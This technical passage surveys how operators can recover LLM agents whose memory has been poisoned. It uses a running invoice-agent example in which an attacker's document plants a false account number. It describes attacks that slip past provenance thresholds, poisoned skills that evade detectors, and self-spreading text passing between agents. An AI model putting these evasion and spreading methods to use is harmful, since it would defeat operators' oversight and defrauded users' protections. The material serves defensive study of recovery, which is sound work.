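3. The suspected roots include all the real ones.
4. Re-executing a memory write on the same inputs always gives the same result.

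The recovered state therefore doesn't depend on the roots. The invoice agent's recovered memory would be the same whatever the attacker's document had contained.

To see why, consider the items in the recovered memory in the order the agent wrote them. Some are original items that the harness never revoked. None of these descends from a suspected root (premise 2), and the suspected roots include the attacker's document (premise 3). The document could have influenced them only through descent (premise 1), so it didn't influence them.

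The remaining items are replacements from re-executed steps. The first replacement was made only from original items that the harness had kept, and by premise 4 nothing else affected the result, so it is clean too. The second was made from kept items and possibly the first replacement, so it is clean for the same reason, and so on to the last one.

Premise 4 is stronger than it needs to be. If the model samples its output again, the new note may be worded differently each time, but the attacker's document still doesn't influence it. Determinism matters only if the operator wants the exact state that a clean run would have produced. An operator who uses a hosted model can therefore remove the attacker's influence.

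Premise 3 allows the operator to name more roots than necessary. If they aren't sure which document caused the false payment, they can name every document from the same sender as a root and accept some extra re-execution. Naming too few roots leaves part of the attack in place.

Premise 2 is harder to check because an operator can't list the links the harness failed to record. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore treats a rollback as complete only for the descendants the operator has found. It recommends that recovery reports also state which descendants remain out of reach. Work the agent skipped is especially easy to miss. If the attacker's document had persuaded the agent to ignore an invoice, there would be no stored item to revoke or step to re-execute.

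The proof covers only the agent's stored state, not external effects such as the payment at step 83. Each of the four premises can also fail in practice, particularly when the compromise leaves no trace in the log.

### When everything looks like a descendant

Complete provenance is difficult to establish for an agent because a language model reads its whole context at once. Any sentence in the context could have influenced any part of the output, and the log records the context and the output but not which sentences influenced which parts.

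The cautious solution is to treat everything in the context as a parent of whatever the model writes next. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted content as tainted until a check outside the model clears it. *APPA* (2026) similarly gives each run a trust label that can fall but never rise. These rules miss very little, but the labels spread until they cover most of the agent's memory, a problem known as label creep.

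Suppose the invoice agent's harness put every memory note into every prompt. The false note from step 52 would then be in the context of all 48 later steps. Including steps 47 and 52, 50 steps would need to be re-executed instead of nine. If the agent worked in a single long conversation, all 54 steps from 47 onward would count as descendants.

A narrower approach looks for recognisable content. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) registers fragments of the text an agent reads and checks whether they appear in its later actions. The system refused at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios, because honest work also reuses text. It also missed an attack in which the agent rewrote a parameter before using it. In the invoice example, a text search would find copies of the attacker's account number, but not a note saying that the supplier's old account is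 closed, even though that note comes from the same document and could stop a genuine payment.

For recovery, it is usually better to mark too many items than too few. Marking an item by mistake leads to some extra model calls and perhaps a changed decision, but a descendant that the harness misses stays in memory. Suppose again that each step costs one euro to re-execute and a second false payment would cost 5,000 euros. Re-executing 50 steps instead of nine costs 41 euros more, which is worthwhile if the narrower method has more than a 0.8% chance of missing something that leads to another false payment.

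The harness can also reduce the number of descendants without guessing at influence. The invoice agent's harness does this by using a fresh context for each invoice and loading only that supplier's notes. Yao and colleagues rely on the same principle, since their graph records which items were in use at each step, not which words mattered.

### Estimating influence

Some researchers try to estimate how much each item in the context influenced the output. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions one such method as a remedy for label creep. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, developed another in detail. MemLineage gives each link between a parent p and a new memory entry c a weight w(p, c) from 0 to 1. The new entry then takes the worst rating among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ (tau):

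rating(c) = max { rating(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The ratings go from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside material, such as a web page. An entry counts as trusted if none of its parents has a weight above the threshold.

Ouyang and Hou compare three ways of setting the weights. The simplest gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which is equivalent to the cautious rule. The second asks another language model to score the influence of each item. The third uses the model's attention values, which show how strongly its calculation connected the output to each part of the input. This method requires access to the model's internals.

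An untrusted rating is certain to reach the end of a chain of entries only if every link has a weight above the threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated a scoring model whose confidence falls with each link. The first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one has 70% of the previous weight, so the third has 0.44 and the fifth has 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 therefore catches a three-link chain but misses a five-link one. If the false bank details passed through several summaries before the agent used them, MemLineage could treat them as trusted.

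An attacker can also exploit the threshold. In one test, trusted material in the same context reduced the weight of the attacker's text to 0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, so the text got through. In another, the agent wrote an entry without recording any parent. Stricter settings stopped both attacks. However, a rule against sensitive actions based on entries without parents also blocked one of four ordinary tasks, in which the agent followed an instruction the user had saved directly.

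Finer tracking preserves more honest work. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate actions, such as payments and e-mails, whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A rule that marked the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13. A rule that checked the source of each parameter blocked every value from the attacker and still let nine of the actions go through. For example, it could replace an attacker's account number with the one on a trusted bill. The tests were scripted, so they don't show how accurately a real model would score influence.

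MemLineage uses its ratings to block actions, but an operator could also use them to choose which items to revoke. The threshold for revoking should be low, because a false note that recovery leaves behind may go unnoticed, whereas the user can still approve an action that MemLineage blocks by mistake.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which suits recovery better because it analyses the log after the run. It looks for text with the same meaning as the untrusted data, for effects on the agent's decisions and for influence that passes through memory into later sessions. In a benchmark of 400 scenarios, it detected the spread of untrusted data substantially better than FIDES, which labels data while the agent runs. NeuroTaint infers influence from the log, so it could miss subtle effects.

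An operator could also test for influence by applying Retro's comparison to the model, re-executing a doubtful step without the false note and comparing the new decision, such as the payee and the amount, with the recorded one. If the two match, the operator can keep the recorded result, and steps that depended only on that result need no further work. With deterministic serving, a different decision would have to come from the changed prompt rather than chance. The test saves no model calls on the doubtful step itself, but it saves calls on later steps and leaves honest decisions unchanged.

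## How well poisoned memory has been cleaned in tests

In Uyar's small experiment, deleting the root was enough to stop the attacks. Larger tests suggest that harmful content often remains after its source is deleted, because the harness has copied it elsewhere. The table shows where the false bank details could remain after the operator deletes the note from step 52.

| Copy | In the invoice agent | Why it can survive |
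|---|---|---|
| Summary | A monthly overview of suppliers | The harness saved it as a separate text |
| Embedding | The list of numbers that represents the note's meaning in a search index | The index may not update when the text goes |
| Cached result | A saved answer to an earlier supplier lookup | The harness can return it without reading the notes |
| Copied note | The second agent's copy from step 70 | It is in another agent's memory |
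| Learned skill | A routine for paying this supplier | Skills have their own library |

Some memory systems also change existing notes when they store a new one. In the version of A-MEM that *MemSecBench* tested, a language model compares each new note with its five nearest neighbours and can update their links and descriptions. A neighbour's description might therefore still mention the attacker's account after the false note is gone.

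In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, by deleting or correcting a source or changing the tool it described. Afterwards, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent, depending on the system and the kind of change.

Learned skills are particularly hard to clean up because they can look harmless. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, planted records of past tasks that presented harmful actions as routine work, such as a "backup" that sent data to an outside address. SkillX, a system that learns skills from such records, turned them into reusable procedures. A language model flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious but only 11.4% of the resulting skills. Harmless-looking names and documentation were part of the reason. In a sample of 30 skills, the model flagged 36.7% when it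 saw only the code and 10.0% when it also saw the name and documentation.

The researchers then gave SkillX 25 tasks that suited the planted skills. It chose a harmful skill in ten of them, and still did so in eight after the researchers deleted the original records. The paper reports this as 80.0% persistence. The deletion did not change the skill library, so the drop from ten to eight may be due to chance. The test also covered only the choice of skill, and no agent carried out the harmful action. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the fact that the skills survived the deletion. An operator can find such skills only if the harness records which experiences each one came from.

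### Asking the agent to clean its own memory

*MemSecBench* tested whether an agent can find and repair poisoned memory without being told what to look for. Its 310 cases cover programming and science, daily life and office work. In one case, which resembles the invoice agent's problem, a supplier's document contains a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The agent remembers the instruction without the date, so in July it pays an obsolete account.

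Each case has three stages:

1. **Write:** the agent meets the harmful content during an ordinary task. Only cases in which the content stays in memory go on to the other two stages.
2. **Execute:** the agent gets a later, harmless task, which shows whether the poisoned memory causes damage.
3. **Forget:** the agent gets a request to check its memory and repair it.

The second and third stages start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory. The agent gets the same repair request in every case, and the request doesn't name the harmful content. The agent is to compare its memory with the authoritative documents in its workspace, correct or delete only what it can confirm is unsafe, and then search again. It may not clear the whole store.

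A repair counts as successful only if the harmful rule no longer guides the agent and every required harmless memory remains. The agents managed both in 56.1% of poisoned cases. In another 30.2%, they removed the harmful rule but lost at least one harmless memory. In 6.4%, they kept the harmless memories but left the harmful rule in effect, and in the remaining 7.3% they failed at both.

The researchers tested two harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes, with three models and four memory systems. "Native" is the harness's own memory, and Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also links notes mentioning the same people or things. The table shows the percentage of poisoned cases in which the repair fully succeeded.

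| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 46.3 | 70.2 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Mem0 | 35.1 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8 | 55.7 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| A-MEM | 87.6 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 21.2 | 48.9 | 24.0 |

A-MEM had both the highest and the lowest rate, so the memory system alone doesn't determine how well an agent repairs itself. The harness made a large difference, with rates averaging 70% for OpenClaw and 42% for Hermes. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but each harness connects to the memory through its own adapter, which may affect what the agent can see and delete.

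A memory system that is easy to poison can still be easy to repair. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing the native memory with A-MEM lowered the success rate of attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but it nearly doubled the rate of successful repairs. An operator choosing a memory system should therefore test both how easily it is poisoned and how easily it is repaired, using the harness and model they plan to run.

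DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the repairs by comparing the memory before and after, not by relying on the agent's account of what it had done. On a sample of 500 judgements from all stages, it agreed with one human reviewer 90.6% of the time and with another 91.8%. The check covered stored entries but not hidden caches, and the agents did no further tasks after the repair, so some that passed might still act on the poisoned content.

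### Deleting by source

*memorywire* describes a test called PurgeBench, which plants 30 poisoned entries in a memory store and then runs a recovery procedure. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of poison removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by the store's resistance to the poison's return. A procedure that keeps all useful memory but removes only 10% of the poison scores at most 0.18. With an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, it could score up to 0.55.

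The entries fall into five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. The best of seven procedures, which scored 0.64, was a simple use of provenance. It deleted every entry whose recorded source was untrusted, and this removed the poison in all classes except the entangled one.

Entangled poison is a harmful instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. In the invoice agent, this could be a bookkeeper's note that gives a supplier's correct payment terms along with the attacker's account number. Deleting memories by source misses the note because the bookkeeper is trusted, and deleting the note itself would lose the payment terms. No automatic procedure removed entangled poison without destroying useful memory. The recovery tool included with *memorywire* sets aside suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person to review.

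Searching for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. The detectors in that test look for typical signs of prompt injection and for leaked secrets, but the poison was plausible false statements. They would probably also miss a false account number for a supplier.

*memorywire* also recommends rollback but reports no PurgeBench score for it, so the two methods can't be compared on this test. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the poisoning could remove entangled poison, but it would also erase legitimate work done after that checkpoint.

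The same developer created PurgeBench, the memory format and the recovery tool. Thirty entries are also too few to estimate how often the method would work elsewhere. The result depends, too, on a clear division between trusted and untrusted sources. The invoice agent gets most of its supplier information from incoming mail. If its operator treated all mail as untrusted, deleting by source would remove the legitimate supplier notes along with the false one.

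### Repairing the work that used a faulty memory

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed a more selective method, which they call dependency-guided rollback repair. It starts once someone has identified the faulty memories:

1. It builds a graph from the log, linking each memory to the claims, plans, actions and answers that used it.
2. It marks everything that follows from the faulty memories along these links.
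3. It unmarks items that also have support from an unaffected source.
4. It deletes the faulty memories. It also sets aside any derived memory that is still marked and contains a detail, such as a number or date, found only in the faulty ones.
5. It re-executes the marked steps that the final answer depends on, and always produces the final answer again.

The third step distinguishes this method from Uyar's, which revokes every descendant. This step saves work, but its check is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to keep an item even if it supports only part of it. In the researchers' example, a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, and the method keeps the plan if an unaffected source supports the destination, although the budget may be wrong. The invoice agent's plan to pay at step 83 could pass the same way, because the genuine invoice supports the amount but not the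 attacker's account number. For payments, the harness should check support for each field separately.

The main test had 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults were poisoned entries, outdated entries, entries belonging to another user, and errors introduced by summarising. Every method used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and was told which memories were faulty. A fixed program checked whether the answers contained the right facts. The researchers then loaded each repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the last request to see whether the fault came back.

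| Method | Correct after repair, of 150 | Still correct when asked again | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 61 | 49 | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the run had retrieved | 51 | 29 | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Audit the memory for harmful entries | 48 | 34 | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Trace causes in the log, without cleaning memory | 91 | 60 | 99.7% | 4.7 |
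| Let a language model plan the repair | 116 | 102 | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 | 94 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair, but re-executing nearly the whole run | 126 | 117 | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective, dependency-guided repair produced the most correct answers at first, but 34 of its 128 successes failed when the agent got the same request again. Letting a language model plan the repair produced more lasting successes, 102 compared with 94. Re-executing nearly the whole run produced the most lasting successes, but it took about four times as many model calls as selective repair. Most of the successes that later failed involved outdated entries, and 78.1% of the outdated-entry cases that selective repair had fixed failed again.

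The ranking changed in a second test of 50 cases adapted from LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark of long-term agent memory. Nearly all contained two to four poisoned entries. Dependency-guided repair gave 34 correct answers and 32 lasting ones. The language model's repairs gave 13 and 12, partly because the model removed only 61.3% of the faulty memories, even though it had been told which they were. Following links mechanically seems to be more reliable when a single attack has left several entries.

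A correct second answer doesn't prove that the memory is clean. In the second test, the method that only traced causes deleted none of the faulty memories, yet only one of its 27 correct answers failed on the second attempt. The faulty memories it left in place could have affected a different request.

Neither test shows much about how well the method cleans up copies of a faulty memory. In the main test, it found 143 memories that might derive from a faulty one, kept 141 because they had other support, and set none aside. In the second test, it set aside one. The method's results therefore come mainly from deleting known faults and redoing the affected work, which is easier than tracking down a false account number in summaries and skills.

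### Withdrawing every descendant first

MemoRepair, a system by Zhao, Dai and colleagues, withdraws faulty memory items and everything derived from them before it repairs anything. It returns a rebuilt item to service only if the item passes its checks and every affected item it was built from has also been repaired.

Withdrawing all affected items before repairing them prevents the agent from using poisoned memory during the repair. If the operator instead rebuilt the invoice agent's payment routine first and left the supplier overview for later, the agent could meanwhile read the false account number in the overview and copy it into a new note, which would not be on the list of items to repair. When the researchers turned off the initial withdrawal, the repair took only about half as long, but all affected items stayed available throughout. The drawback of withdrawal is that the agent has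 to work without those memories for a while.

For each withdrawn item, MemoRepair decides whether it can repeat the original calculation, have a model write a new version, or only remove the item. It can also adjust skills that are stored in model weights, which is a separate problem. Rebuilding everything may take too much work, so MemoRepair chooses the set S of items that maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ), summed over the items i in S

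Here wᵢ is the value of having item i back, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to cost. If an item in S needs another affected item, that item must also be in S. The researchers used a λ of 0.3 in their main tests. At that setting, a supplier overview with a value of 1 and a cost of 5 would contribute 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it wouldn't be worth rebuilding for its own sake. But a payment routine built from the overview, with a value of 4 and a cost of 3, would contribute 3.1. Together they would contribute 2.6, so MemoRepair would rebuild both. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

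The researchers tested this on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and MemoryArena, a collection of tasks spread over several sessions. The table compares MemoRepair with rebuilding every item that can be rebuilt. The percentages are shares of the descendants that MemoRepair hadn't marked for removal.

| Change to the source | Benchmark | Restored by rebuilding everything possible | Restored by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost compared with rebuilding everything |
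|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | ToolBench | 24.6% | 22.4% | 61% |
| Corrected | ToolBench | 48.8% | 45.1% | 57% |
| Tool or interface changed | ToolBench | 38.7% | 36.5% | 66% |
| Deleted | MemoryArena | 5.5% | 5.1% | 62% |
| Corrected | MemoryArena | 35.6% | 33.1% | 76% |
| Tool or interface changed | MemoryArena | 18.4% | 17.0% | 64% |

MemoRepair restored over 90% of what a full rebuild restored, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But the full rebuild itself restored less than half of the items, and only 5.5% after a deletion in MemoryArena, where most items couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

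The repair restored more items when the researchers supplied a corrected source. The invoice agent's operator should therefore get the supplier's real account number before starting the repair. The harness could then use that number to rebuild the payment routine and check it. If the repair only deleted the false note, the routine might have to stay out of service.

After MemoRepair finished, none of the affected items were still in use in their old form. This follows directly from withdrawing everything first, provided that the provenance records are complete. The researchers also tested incomplete records by removing some links at random:

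| Provenance links missing | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Small gaps matter so much because one missing link can hide a whole branch of descendants. If the invoice agent's harness failed to record that the overview came from the false note, MemoRepair would miss the overview and every routine and summary made from it. An attacker who can choose which link to break might do more damage than these random gaps.

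The checks on rebuilt items also need to cover more than format. MemoRepair let through 88.6% of faulty items when it checked only their structure, and 29.8% when it checked only whether they still worked on test tasks. The full set of checks, which includes these two, caught all of them. The researchers warn that an item can still pass and be wrong in a situation the checks don't cover.

### What the tests leave out

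Apart from *MemSecBench*, these tests largely did not require finding the poison. Wang, Yu and colleagues told their method which memories were faulty; Zhao, Dai and colleagues specified which source had changed; and PurgeBench's best procedure relied on source labels. *MemSecBench* let the agent search for the poison itself, but its workspace contained authoritative documents that the agent could compare with its memory. The invoice agent may have no such document, since its only record of the supplier's new account could be the attacker's letter.

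The faults were also easier to notice than those a patient attacker would plant. Wang, Yu and colleagues kept a case only if the fault changed the final answer. The tests of MemoRepair used ordinary deletions, corrections and tool changes, and nobody tried to hide copies from it.

Most of the tests used little memory, while an agent in service may have months of it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested poisoning after agents had built up a long history of harmless conversations. Poisoning had a weaker effect in every memory system tested, because the agent's memory searches had more harmless entries to return instead of the poisoned ones. A long history also makes a cleaning method harder to judge, because the agent may behave well after the repair only because its search didn't return the poison.

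A good test has to examine both the stored memory and the agent's behaviour. *MemPoison* (2026) includes a behavioural test that deletes the poisoned entry, runs the memory search again and checks whether the agent's answer becomes clean. *MemSecBench* inspects the memory itself and doesn't count a harmful entry as repaired if it has only moved lower in the search results. The method proposed in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which gradually weakens suspicious memories and strengthens harmless ones, could fail this criterion. A weakened entry might still affect a request that matches it closely.

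Language models judged the results in *SkillJack* and *MemSecBench*. In *SkillJack*, the same model that had turned the records into skills also judged the results, and its verdict on a skill depended partly on the skill's label. Wang, Yu and colleagues used a fixed program, which is harder to mislead but checks only the facts the researchers listed in advance.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because a single success proves that an attack works, while a recovery has to hold wherever the harmful content might become active again. It covers 683 papers and finds little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens once a repaired agent starts learning again.

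### Which method worked best

When provenance was complete and the root was known, tracing and withdrawing all its descendants gave the strongest protection. This also preserved the most useful memory when a correct replacement for the faulty source was available. The invoice agent's operator is in this position if the harness has recorded every link and the supplier has confirmed the real account number by phone.

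If the links may be incomplete, the operator should redo more of the work. In the test by Wang, Yu and colleagues, re-executing nearly the whole run left the fewest relapses. It took 24 model calls per case, which cost little compared with a second false payment. That test supplied accurate links, though, so it doesn't show how well broad re-execution compensates for missing ones. Returning to a checkpoint from before the attack doesn't rely on the links.

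When the operator knows only that the poison came from a certain kind of source, deleting by source is reasonable if little honest memory came from there. An operator who has no suspected root can ask the agent to review its own memory. That worked in 86% to 93% of cases with GPT-5.5 and OpenClaw but in as few as 21% with another combination, and when it failed, it usually lost honest memories. The operator should therefore save a copy of the memory first and compare the two versions before accepting the result. A person still has to separate genuine from false content when both are in the same note.

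## Restoring several agents that share messages and memory

If an operator cleans only the invoice agent, the false bank details remain in the second agent, which keeps the supplier records and copied the note at step 70. Rolling the invoice agent back to checkpoint 40 also makes the two agents' states inconsistent, because the records agent has then received a note that the invoice agent hasn't written yet. No run without a rollback could have produced this combination of states.

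### Consistent cuts

A cut consists of one state for each agent. It is consistent if, for every message it shows as received, it also shows the sending. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, expressed this as a count. Suppose that at the chosen points one agent has sent n messages to another, which has received m of them. A consistent cut requires

m ≤ n

for every pair of agents, in each direction. If the channel delivers messages in order, messages m + 1 to n are still in transit.

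Their example is a pair of programs that pass a single token back and forth. If someone records the first program while it holds the token, then records the connection just after the program has sent the token, the combined record shows two tokens, although the system only ever had one.

In the timeline below, C marks a checkpoint, S marks where one agent sends the false note, and R marks where the other receives it. The agents exchange no other messages.

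```
step           40             55   60        70   75   80             95   100
invoice agent  C-------------------C---------S---------C-------------------C

|
records agent  ---------------C--------------R----C-------------------C-----
```

| Invoice agent at | Records agent at | Consistent | Free of the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 55 | Yes | No, the invoice agent wrote it at step 52 |
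| 80 | 55 | Yes, with the note in transit | No |
| 40 | 75 | No, since m = 1 and n = 0 | No, the records agent has it |

The operator needs the cut in the first row. The third row shows how crash recovery can spread an attack. After a crash, a system with reliable channels has to deliver the messages that were in transit, which here would send the false note to the records agent again.

Agents can keep running while a consistent cut is taken. In Chandy and Lamport's algorithm, the first program saves its state and then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before any further messages. A program that receives its first marker saves its state before it reads anything more from that channel. It then records every message that arrives on each other channel until that channel's marker arrives, since those messages were in transit. With language-model agents, the harness should handle the markers,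 because a model might ignore them or reply to them.

Wu, Li and colleagues applied this model to agents. They treat a main agent, a subagent and the workspace files as separate processes, so a cut can be inconsistent even within one agent. Their model does not represent messages in transit separately, and includes them only if a framework saves them as part of some process's state.

### The domino effect

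Agents that choose their own checkpoint times may have no useful consistent cut. Suppose the invoice agent saves every 20 steps and the records agent saves at steps 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95. The invoice agent sends a message at steps 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the records agent sends one at steps 18, 38, 58 and 78.

This time, the invoice agent crashes at step 95 without an attack and returns to checkpoint 80. This cancels the message it sent at step 90, so the records agent has to return to checkpoint 75. That cancels the records agent's message from step 78, which is part of the invoice agent's checkpoint 80, so the invoice agent has to go back further, to checkpoint 60. Canceling its message from step 70 forces the records agent back to 55, and canceling the records agent's message from step 58 forces the invoice agent back to 40. This continues until both agents are at step 0 and can't use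 any of the nine checkpoints they saved between them.

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes this domino effect and two main ways to prevent it. In the simplest form of coordinated checkpointing, a coordinator asks every process to stop, empty its channels and save a tentative checkpoint. Once all have confirmed, the coordinator tells them to make the checkpoints permanent. These checkpoints always form a consistent cut, and each process needs to keep only its latest one.

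Agents need more than one checkpoint to recover from an attack. If the invoice and records agents saved a joint checkpoint at step 80 and deleted everything older, the only consistent cut left would contain the false note in both memories. They should therefore keep a long series of joint checkpoints.

The other method is message logging. Each process logs the messages it receives and everything else needed for replay, so after a crash it can return to the state it was in when it failed. That state accounts for every message the other processes received from it, so they don't have to roll back. Johnson and Zwaenepoel showed in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing* that the domino effect cannot occur if every message is eventually logged.

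A process can wait for each log entry to reach storage before making its effects visible to others, which slows it down. It can also continue while the entries are still being written, but then a crash may lose the newest ones. If another process has already acted on a message that can no longer be reproduced, that process has to roll back too. The delay from waiting is probably acceptable for agents, because writing a log entry takes far less time than calling a model.

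Elnozahy and colleagues exclude failures in which a process acts arbitrarily instead of stopping, as a compromised agent does. Replaying every logged message would deliver the false note again. The operator can still save work by loading the records agent's checkpoint 55 and replaying its log to the end of step 69 without the note. The honest message that the invoice agent sent at step 50 stays valid as long as the operator also keeps the recorded result of that step. If the invoice agent re-executed step 50 and wrote something different, the records agent would again have a message in its memory that nobody had sent.

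### How poison spreads between agents

A consistent cut makes the agents' records of their messages to each other agree, but the attack can recur if any copy of the false bank details remains outside the cut. Suppose the operator cleans the invoice agent but forgets the records agent. When the same supplier's next invoice arrives, the invoice agent looks up the bank details and gets the attacker's account number from the records agent, which it trusts.

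*Mind Viruses* (2026) measured this kind of spread with text that makes agents pass it on. It connected agents in pairs and wiped their conversations after each session, so the text survived only if an agent wrote it to a file. The agents started with a memory file and a second file that the harness inserted into the system prompt every time, which made the second file an especially good place for the text to persist. In one example, the infection rate at the third hop, after the text had passed through two agents, was about 16%. Restarting such agents wouldn't remove text saved in a file, since the wipe between sessions is already a restart.

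*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) calls an agent goal-infected if its memory preserves the attacker's goal, and fully infected if its memory also preserves enough of the method to spread the attack further. An operator who tests only whether the agents still infect each other would miss those that are goal-infected but not fully infected. In the study's runs, 90% of the delays between one hop and the next were at most three time steps, but the rest were longer, so a short quiet period doesn't prove that the spread has stopped.

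The false bank details can spread without any special method because the two agents exchange supplier data as part of their work. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which poisoned content spread more readily through shared memory than between agents with separate memories. They also cite a 2026 study of biased judgements stored in a shared memory, which found no level of contamination that was safe for the agents that later used it, even with an ideal procedure for consolidating the memory.

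Other agents may not stop an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed multi-agent runs in which the errors were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. In 72% of the runs, there was evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state.

The age of an infection affects how to remove it. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) presents a defence for agents that keep albums of images, some of which carry an attack. Its detector shows that an agent is infected but not which image is responsible. If the infection is recent, the image is usually among the newest in the album, so a short rollback removes it. If the infection is older, the image is deeper in the album, and the defence has to search for it to avoid deleting harmless images.

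### The order of work

Cleaning agents one after another while they can still communicate allows reinfection. The safe order is:

1. **Freeze every agent that could have received the poison**, including those that seem to work normally, along with any scheduled jobs that would restart them.
2. **Cut the channels.** Hold back messages in transit and make shared memory and folders read-only. Keep the held messages, because investigators need them.
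3. **Find the descendants across all agents.** Starting from the root, follow each message and shared entry into the next agent until the search finds nothing new.
4. **Restore the agents and the shared stores**, either to a clean and consistent cut or by selective recovery.
5. **Reconnect them** once all are clean, and deliver only those held messages that don't descend from the root.

If the channel stayed open, the invoice agent, once cleaned, could look up the supplier before the records agent was cleaned, then store the account number in a new entry that isn't on the list of descendants. MemoRepair prevents the same problem within one agent's memory by withdrawing all affected items first.

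The third step requires logs that can be matched across agents. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a method in which the sender attaches its identity and current checkpoint interval to every message, and the receiver records them. An agent's harness could also attach the identifiers of the memory entries used in the message. The operator could then trace the note from step 52 directly to the copy from step 70. Agents found to have no descendants can resume work before the others if the provenance is complete.

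### Repair across services with different owners

This procedure needs someone with the authority to freeze every agent. If another company runs the records agent, the invoice agent's operator can only ask that company to cooperate. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system built for this situation. Each service repairs its own data and then notifies the others of past exchanges that were wrong.

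In normal operation, Aire gives every request and response an identifier that both sides record. Repair begins when an administrator identifies the harmful request. Aire then repairs the service's own data by selective re-execution, as Retro does on a single computer. If this changes what the service should have sent to another service, Aire sends that service a repair message. The message can replace or delete an old request, insert one that should have happened, or correct an old response. The receiving service checks whether the sender may make this change, repairs itself and passes on further corrections.

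Recovery doesn't require a central coordinator that everyone trusts, and no one has to wait for a service that is offline. If waiting were required, attackers could block recovery by adding their own server to the affected services and never answering.

In the main test, an administrator had mistakenly switched on a debugging option in a login service. The attacker used it to register on a question-and-answer site under someone else's name and posted a question containing code, which the site automatically copied to a third service. The administrator only had to cancel the change to the login service. Aire then removed the account, the question and the copied code:

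| Service | Requests re-executed | Requests in total |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 2 | 9 |
| Question-and-answer site | 105 | 2,196 |
| Code-sharing service | 1 | 496 |

The question-and-answer site needed the most repair because many honest users had opened the page that listed the attacker's question. Repairing the site took 84 seconds, less than half as long as the original activity. When the researchers took the code-sharing service offline, the other two services recovered without it, and it caught up once it was back online. Aire also undid three attacks on a group of shared spreadsheets. Aire added 19% to 30% to the processor load and stored 6 to 9 KB per request.

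Expired credentials blocked some repairs until the user logged in again. This matters for agents because the operator normally replaces all credentials after a compromise. The operator should first arrange new credentials for the repair messages, or the other company's service will reject those messages.

Aire can repair only services that run it, and it trusts each service's operating system and database. It can't take back information that the attacker has already read. If agents reword their answers during replay, Aire could also send corrections to agents that the attack never reached, unless it compared only separate fields such as the account number.

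### Shared logs

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, designed an agent system at Meta around a log instead of adding one afterwards. Each agent has its own log on a remote service, and the agent's separate components communicate only through it:

- The driver calls the model and writes the proposed action to the log.
- One or more voters check the action. They can be fixed rules or language models.
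- The decider counts the votes and approves or rejects the action.
- The executor carries out approved actions and logs the results.

Agents message each other by adding a mail entry to the recipient's log, which records the message before the recipient's model reads it, as message logging requires. The log also contains the model's outputs, so a restarted driver can rebuild the conversation exactly.

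The executor needs different treatment because it changes the outside world. After a restart, it logs the restart instead of simply repeating its last action. The model then proposes ways to find out how far the action got and whether to finish or undo it. The voters review these proposals like any others.

In one test, an agent computing checksums for 2,000 folders exceeded its time limit. A recovery agent read the log and found that 1,184 folders were done and that the code was listing files inefficiently. After about half a minute of investigation, it rewrote the code and finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The failure was an accident, so the log contained nothing meant to mislead the recovery agent. After an attack, the log would contain the attacker's text, which could deceive the recovery agent too.

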